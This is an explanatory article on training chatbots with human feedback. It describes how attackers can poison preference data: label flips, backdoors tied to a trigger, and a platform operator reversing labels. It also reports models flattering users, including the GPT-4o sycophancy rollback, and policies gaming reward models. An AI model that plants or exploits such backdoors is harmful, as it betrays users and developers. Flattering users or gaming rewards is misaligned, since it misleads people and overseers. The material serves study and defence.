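# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a continuing check on AI models, and its limits against data poisoning

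## What are reinforcement learning from human feedback and data poisoning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people prefer. People compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers as they would. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers use RLHF because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as tact or the right degree of caution, is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise in an answer. Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. In RLHF, the obvious target is the record of human choices, because anyone who can falsify it can change the reward model's scores and, through them, the language model.

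The method began with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents on both without showing them the game score or any other programmed reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers trained a neural network on these choices to serve as the reward function. Most of the tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make it continue a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and they used 60,000 to train it to summarise articles.

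Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the method famous with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They applied it to GPT-3, using requests from OpenAI's customers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Annotators (people paid to compare or rate answers) preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

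### One prompt through the four steps

One sample prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A model that has only learned to predict the next word of web pages might follow this with more requests of the same kind. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to answer the request instead. Annotators write thousands of good answers by hand, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step and hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test.

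In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt. Suppose answer A makes five concrete suggestions and answer B recommends a positive attitude in five different ways. An annotator reads both and picks A. The record of that choice is a preference label. To get more labels from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, which yields six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. They did this for 33,000 prompts. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered high for such a task. Because honest labels often contradict each other, a single false one does not stand out.

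The third step turns the labels into a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer and trained what remained to output one number for a prompt and an answer. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model ties that number to human choices:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

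Training looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $D$ for the dataset of preference labels, $y_w$ for the answer the annotator preferred, and $y_l$ for the rejected answer. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The loss for a pair is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's score rises above the preferred answer's.

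A worked case shows what the fitted numbers mean. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and write $\Delta$ for the gap $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$. The average loss on this pair is $-0.8\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.8$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.8$, that is, at

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The gap between two answers' reward scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 99% majority gives about 4.6. Only the gap matters, and adding ten points to both scores leaves it unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the whole scale until the answers annotators had written themselves averaged zero.

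Developers don't collect a hundred votes on every pair. In the public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that much poisoning research uses, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. The reward model has to estimate the 80% from many similar pairs. This lets it score answers no one has rated, but it also means that a false label on one prompt can affect the scores for others.

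In the fourth step the language model, which from here on goes by the name of the policy, trains against the reward model. The policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. It receives the prompt about careers and writes a fresh answer; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step and no new human labels at all. The objective is

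$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ generates for prompts $x$, with $D$ now supplying only the prompts. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the first step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

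The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of text. Its scores are unreliable outside that range, and a policy trained hard enough will learn to produce text that the reward model scores too highly. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment in one test, and noted that the policy would have produced incoherent text without the penalty.

When the penalty weight $\beta$ is small, training turns a modest majority among the labels into near-unanimity in the model, even if an attacker manufactured that majority. In the objective's exact solution, the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a reward gap of 1.39 in A's favor makes A four times as likely as B when $\beta = 1$, which reproduces the human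 split of 80 to 20. When $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $4^{10}$ to one, more than a million. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction.

Developers can also go round again, collecting new labels on the improved policy's answers and repeating the last two steps.

### Training without a separate reward model

PPO is laborious. It keeps several models in memory and has to generate new text throughout. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on reading the exact solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy:

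$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which no one can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the scores of A and B, which is all the Bradley-Terry formula uses. The policy can therefore replace the reward model, with an answer's score given by how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model did. The developer puts these implied scores into the loss from the third step and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger effect for pairs that the implied scores currently rank in the wrong order. An attacker's false label thus affects the policy directly, whereas under PPO it must first distort the reward model, and the distortion must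 then carry over to answers that the policy itself generates.

DPO needs pairs of answers, but most chatbot users never see two answers side by side. At best, they click a thumb up or down under the one they got. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), described in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), learns from these single votes. It scores an answer in nearly the same way as DPO, by how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model did. It then compares that score with a baseline, which is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model in general. Training moves the scores of upvoted answers above the baseline and those of downvoted answers below it. If the policy raises an upvoted answer's score by shifting everything, the baseline rises too, so the gain does not count. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky,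 whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

KTO, which learns from single votes, matched or beat DPO in experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues on models with one to 30 billion parameters. They mostly used GPT-4 to judge quality. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the positive examples. Developers have also used KTO for narrower purposes. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses a version of it to make reasoning models more accurate about facts.

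In KTO, an example whose implied score is already extreme has almost no effect on training. This includes an upvote on an answer that the policy is extremely unlikely to produce. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as a possible safeguard against mislabelled data, but concede that it may also discard examples that are hard and correct. Their argument is about random errors, whereas an attacker can choose to mislabel answers that do affect training.

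### Poisoned data, flipped labels and backdoors

Some writers use "poisoning" only for inserting corrupt examples and treat changing labels as a separate attack. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, use it for any modification of a model's training data. The wider sense is more useful here because both kinds of tampering affect the same loss function.

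A label flip reverses an existing preference label, so a record that A beat B becomes a record that B beat A. Injected data are new examples that the attacker contributes, either new votes on existing answers or whole new sets of prompt, answers and label. A flip has more effect than an added vote because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In the 80% case, suppose there are 100 votes, 80 for A and 20 for B. Reversing 30 of A's votes leaves 50 on each side and a reward gap of zero. An attacker who can only add votes would need 60 false ones for B to get the same result. But flipping requires access to labels that someone else has given, whereas anyone who can take part can add votes.

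Some poisoning makes a model worse, or biased on some subject, for everyone who uses it. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase or other feature the attacker has chosen. To plant a backdoor through RLHF, the attacker wants a reward model that ranks answers properly on ordinary prompts and reverses its ranking when the trigger is present. RLHF then trains the policy to produce the answers this reward model scores highly, both with and without the trigger. Tests on ordinary prompts tend to miss the backdoor because those prompts do not contain the trigger.

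The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, a rate of 0.5% meant 212 conversations and a rate of 10% meant 4,253. Some papers instead give the rate as a share of only the examples on the attacker's chosen topic, which produces a much larger figure than the share of the whole dataset.

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, count in that second way. In their attack, a customer submits a preference dataset to a platform for training. The attacker, who is neither an annotator nor a user, runs the platform or has tampered with its open-source software. The platform finds pairs on a topic the attacker cares about and reverses their labels. It trains as promised on data that don't touch the topic, so it looks normal to customers with such data.

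In the test case, the customer wanted a model that produced less hate speech. A quarter of the dataset's 6,192 preference pairs contained hate speech, and Entezami and Naseh reversed the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of that quarter, or roughly 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. Reversing all of these labels lowered one small reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Reversing half of them lowered the second model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a customer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

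Entezami and Naseh then trained three versions of GPT-2, the largest with 762 million parameters, against the corrupted reward models and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The scores shifted, usually downwards, even when the platform had reversed only a quarter of the targeted labels, though the pattern varied between models. This is decent evidence that selectively flipping labels affects the policy. It is weaker evidence about how much hate speech a reader would see, because the clean reward model was also small and matches human choices about two-thirds of the time, and no humans rated the outputs. They acknowledge both the small scale and the lack of human evaluation.

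The platform operator is one of four attackers who matter for RLHF, and they differ mainly in which parts of a training example they control. Rando and Tramèr study the paid annotator, who writes the prompt and gives the label but can't change the model's two answers. In the last step of RLHF, the reward model does the scoring, so the annotator controls only the prompt.

An ordinary user has fewer ways to poison the data. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, customers supplied prompts, at most 200 from each account, and contractors ranked the answers, so customers could not label anything. If a developer trains on upvotes and downvotes, users can also label the answers they receive. Entezami and Naseh describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which malicious users, who can only converse with the model, put trigger words into their prompts to influence the preference data the company collects.

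The publisher of a public preference dataset can control everything in it. Rafailov and colleagues remark that practitioners would like to reuse such datasets instead of gathering their own labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically what an attacker can do by adding pairs to an existing dataset or by writing all of it. It assumes a strong attacker who, for example, knows the full training set-up and can find an answer that differs from a given one in whatever way he needs. If the developer uses PPO, even this attacker does not write the answers used in the last step of training, because the policy generates them. DPO has no such step, so the policy trains directly on the attacker's text.

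The table shows what each attacker controls in the preference data. The entry for the platform operator covers only the attack that Entezami and Naseh tested. Someone who runs the training software could in principle alter the prompts and answers too.

| Attacker | Prompt | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Yes, where annotators write their own prompts | No, the model writes them | Yes, for the assigned comparisons |
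| Ordinary user | Yes, in the user's own conversations | No, the model writes them | Only where the developer trains on user votes |
| Publisher of a public preference dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator of a labelling or training platform | No, the customer supplies them | No, the customer supplies them | Yes, by reversing labels in the customer's data |

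## How does repeated human feedback keep a model in line?

In each round of iterated RLHF, annotators compare answers generated by the current policy. The developer adds their preference labels to those from earlier rounds, trains a new reward model on all the labels, and then trains the policy against that reward model. If the new policy outperforms the old one in tests, the developer releases it to users or uses it to generate answers for another round.

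*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic ran such a loop on a 52-billion-parameter language model. Annotators talked with the model, and at every turn they saw two possible answers and chose one to continue the conversation. When the answers came from different versions of the model, each choice served both as a training label and as a vote on which version was better.

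To test their Llama 2 chat models more cheaply, Meta's researchers used reward-model scores to choose among candidate policies and saved human evaluation for major versions (*Llama 2*, 2023). Because training raises the reward model's score whether or not the answers improve, they also scored the candidates with a second reward model trained on public datasets. They found no sign that the scores had drifted away from human preferences.

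### Why one round is not enough

In a hypothetical first round, annotators see careers advice with one to five suggestions and mostly prefer the longer lists. A reward model can fit those labels by rewarding length. Training then moves the policy to ten suggestions and later to forty. No annotator has compared lists that long, and the score keeps rising long after a reader would have given up. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They use "over-optimisation" to mean training against a reward model past the point where it helps.

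Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human raters, because measuring the effect with people would have required a great many ratings at every stage of training. They took Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, which has six billion parameters, as the "gold" standard and defined its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO in some runs and best-of-$n$ sampling in others, and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way. Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't change the policy itself. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and only the one with the highest proxy score counts.

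With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. These formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how much the gold score gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain runs out. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score in the PPO formula peaks at about 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and falls back to zero when $d$ reaches 7.4. A developer who trained that far would have a policy no better than the original, but the reward model would rate it much higher.

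In the PPO experiments, $\beta$ shrank steadily as the proxy reward model grew, so a larger proxy allowed more training before the true reward fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

They offer two explanations for the gap between the scores. The first is noise, because some answers get a high proxy score by luck, and selecting the top scorers selects for luck as well as quality. Under fairly mild assumptions, this slows the improvement but can't reverse it. They think the actual fall comes mainly from the second, which is answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For those answers, a high score is only weakly related to quality.

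In these experiments, the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near familiar text, worked like stopping the training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that both findings may depend on their settings.

DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fit the relation between distance and win rate well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

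One remedy is to collect more labels at the start, but this helps slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the gain by about 12%. A straight line fitted badly, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form remains open.

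Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simplified case, in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy can at most learn to pick the best of those. The expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, moving the policy further can't raise this limit.

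Random mistakes in the labels had little effect on the results. In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them, and the curve kept its shape. But such errors fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, and an attacker would not restrict himself to those. The experiments used no human labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

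### What fresh labels add

The upper limit assumes the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. In iterated RLHF, the labels from one round shape the answers that annotators see in the next, so annotators label the kind of answer the policy has started to write.

Gao and colleagues work out what this could be worth. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and that each round begins with a reward model as good, for the current policy's answers, as the first was for the initial policy's. The gains then add up:

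$$R = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,\big(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\big)$$

Repeating the feedback for $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the score. This offsets the $\beta$ term, which reflects unfamiliar answers, but does not change the noise in $\alpha$. Taken literally, the formula makes the highest attainable score proportional to the number of rounds, so four rounds would raise the peak in the invented example from 1.36 to 5.4. Gao and colleagues did not expect the formula to hold for every number of rounds, and they left testing it to others.

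Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a gold model instead of annotators. They used small models, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. In each round the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. After one round, a policy that had moved too far from its starting point had a negative gold score. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh each round still had a positive score at that distance. But the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers tried. The repeated gains that Gao and colleagues' formula predicts therefore shrank quickly, at least at this scale.

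The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky. In one such series, the policy over-optimised early, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model in a later round does not reliably undo what an earlier round trained into the policy.

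Bai and colleagues found evidence that fresh labels improve a policy more than old ones. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their initial model, and another on the same number of comparisons drawn equally from the initial model, best-of-$n$ sampling and the policies of their weekly loop. All other settings were the same. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy, and since both datasets were the same size, the improvement did not come from having more data.

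Answers become harder to judge as they improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with the annotators on 74% of pairs from the initial model, 70% of those from best-of-$n$ sampling and 67% of those from the loop. It also considerably overestimated how often people would prefer the newest policies, partly because the annotators' conversations with these policies differed from the prompts on which the developers had tested them.

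### The loop at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues updated their policies roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons from them, in addition to about 140,000 already gathered from earlier models. Early in the project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, so one dishonest person could have supplied a large share. The researchers chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing and did not filter them by their labels. When they later compared those labels with their own judgements, the two agreed only about 63% of the time.

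Meta worked on a larger scale for *Llama 2*. Its annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons, which arrived in weekly batches, and its researchers trained five successive versions of the policy. Before training each new version, the researchers collected labels on the latest policy's answers to keep the reward model accurate on such answers. The annotators wrote their own prompts and compared answers from two different variants of the model.

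The measured gain depends on the judge. According to Meta's reward models, the policy beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version won more than 60% of comparisons. But on a separate set of about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties. The prompts differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are a reason to be cautious about measuring progress by reward model scores.

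The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Until then, the researchers had trained each version only on the best answers from the version before. They then included the best answers from all earlier versions and report that this solved the problem, but they give no figures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of human feedback and training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on every label available at the time. It trained the policy with DPO, mainly on the latest batches, because their answers were most like the policy's own. As the model improved, the researchers asked annotators for harder prompts in the areas where it lagged. They discarded pairs in which annotators saw little difference. Annotators sometimes also edited the winning answer, producing a third, better version for training.

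This process takes time and money, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method. It is also hard for outsiders to reproduce. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to running the loop with public tools, notes that the data and training details behind Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude are not fully accessible.

### Which faults the loop corrects well

If a fault appears in 1% of answers, annotators who make 10,000 comparisons will read 20,000 answers and encounter the fault about 200 times. In about 198 pairs, only one of the two answers will have the fault, and only these pairs can teach the reward model that the fault is bad.

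How much the reward model learns from these comparisons depends on how often annotators notice the fault. If they notice it and reject the faulty answer 60% of the time, and otherwise choose at random, the clean answer wins about 158 of the 198 comparisons, which is a clear signal. If they notice it only 10% of the time, the clean answer wins about 109, compared with 99, give or take 7, by chance. A reward model trained on so few comparisons could hardly distinguish such a fault from a harmless quirk. A fault that occurs in one answer in 100,000 would most likely not appear in the sample at all, and a backdoor won't appear if no annotator types its trigger.

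Reward models learn obvious differences between answers more easily than subtle ones, as Meta's figures for Llama 2 show. When annotators had rated one answer "significantly better", the helpfulness reward model picked the same answer 80.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67.5% when they had rated it only "better", and to 54.7%, close to guessing, when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Annotators also agreed with one another more often on the clear cases.

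So repeated feedback should work best on faults that are common, visible and easy to judge. The reports contain several, including two that anyone would have noticed after reading a few dozen answers. An early policy at Anthropic recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed even slight unhappiness. In Llama 3's early rounds, the training data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies.

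But labels alone did not fix these faults. Bai and colleagues traced the talk of therapy to how they had collected data on harmful requests. They had asked annotators to choose the *more* harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but very little about what a good reply would be. More labels of that kind would not have taught it that. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help only partly solved the problem, and the researchers hoped to solve it more fully by collecting new data in which annotators would choose the best answer. Meta dealt with the emojis and apologies by writing rules that removed or rebalanced the offending examples. In practice, the correction also depends on developers who read what the model writes and know how they produced the data.

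Annotators can still miss visible faults if checking for them takes any effort. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The annotators often preferred answers with web links that did not work, though one click would have shown this. Even a careful annotator may like sycophancy in an answer.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

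By the time of Llama 3, people made only some of the judgements. Models generated most of the examples Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3. For each prompt from the annotators, the latest policy typically generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model selected the best one as a training example. A single human label, whether true or false, could therefore influence the choice of many examples that no person had compared.

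Meta then filtered the examples further, keeping those with a reward-model score in the top quarter or full marks from an earlier version of Llama 3. The two methods often disagreed about which examples were good. Combining them caught the most good examples in Meta's own tests, but the disagreement also means that at least one method was often wrong.

Running computer code is a better way to check it. At first, the largest Llama 3 model gained nothing from training on its own programs, and sometimes got worse. Meta then had the model write about a million coding dialogues and checked the solutions with syntax checkers and with tests that the model had also written. When a solution failed, Meta gave the model the error message and had it try again. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The method is cheap and does not depend on how an answer looks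 to a reader, although a faulty program can pass a poor test.

When Meta could not run the code, for instance because a user had asked for only a fragment, it used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score the code for correctness and style. Meta at first kept only the examples with full marks, but the model's benchmark results fell because this filter removed too many difficult problems. The researchers then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. These were Meta's methods in mid-2024, and Meta and other developers may work differently now.

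## What does human feedback get wrong when nobody is attacking it?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered its users. Nobody had tampered with the training data. OpenAI attributed the flattery partly to ordinary users clicking thumbs up on answers they liked. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

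OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety, and adherence to the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' upvotes and downvotes, changed the model's memory of users, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

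A hypothetical example shows how this can happen while the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user votes score the flattering answer two points higher. If votes get a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 minus 0.4). If votes get a third, the two answers tie, and with any more weight on votes, training favours the flattering answer.

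Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

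The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured, among other things, thumbs up and thumbs down, the same ratings the update had trained the model to improve. Casper, Davies and colleagues had described the general problem two years earlier in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). When human approval is used both to train a model and to evaluate it, the training and the evaluation tend to fail together.

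The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was endorsing people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

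OpenAI promised to treat behaviour faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback. The company did not need a new goal, because its Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

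It is uncertain how much of the fault came from the votes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the separate changes. Fortune also reported that a hacker claimed to have found suspicious differences between the system prompts before and after the rollback, so the instructions may have contributed. Votes probably helped cause the fault, and complaints and usage data helped expose it within three days, but only after the model had reached everyone.

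### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) showed that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

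They then looked for the cause in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from these descriptions. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that raised that chance the most. Truthfulness also raised it.

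Six points is enough to matter because training enlarges small majorities. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, a split of 56 to 44 can become odds of about eleven to one.

The results were mixed, since agreement is only one of many things annotators reward. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise a text its user liked and to repeat a user's mistake. But when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

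In a further test, the researchers generated a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with each of 266 common misconceptions and compared it with a truthful one. Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers without internet access also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes, and some of the sycophantic answers must have persuaded them.

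In more recent work, the human preference for agreement looks weaker and much more dependent on how developers collect the labels. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had an AI grader, which matched human verdicts about 92% of the time, judge both the user's claim and how far each answer endorsed it. The table gives their results for three datasets. The gap is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one; in the remaining pairs, the answers were equally agreeable.

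| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred the more agreeable answer | Preferred the less agreeable answer | Gap | Gap where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public dataset | Crowd-workers in the role of user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | Volunteers using the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
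| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, recruited to study differing values | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The datasets disagree in the last column, which matters most for sycophancy. Visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that sided with a user who was in the wrong, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that did not. The prompts and models differed as well as the people, so the table can't show which difference was responsible. But the disagreement makes it hard to claim that people in general reward flattery.

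Human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with three to eight billion parameters on three benchmarks after every stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

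That is partial evidence against preference training as a cause of sycophancy, but the training also did little to correct it. In the other five comparisons, it lowered sycophancy by at most about six points. The finished models still gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user in 43% to 68% of cases, and sided with the user's stated opinion more than 90% of the time. These are small models trained with DPO or a related method, and the comparisons don't test what happens when a developer adds a reward for thumbs up, as OpenAI did.

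Sycophancy also depends on what information a model has about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI also saw memory worsen GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Annotators who compare answers to isolated prompts would miss this fault.

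### Answers that convince without being correct

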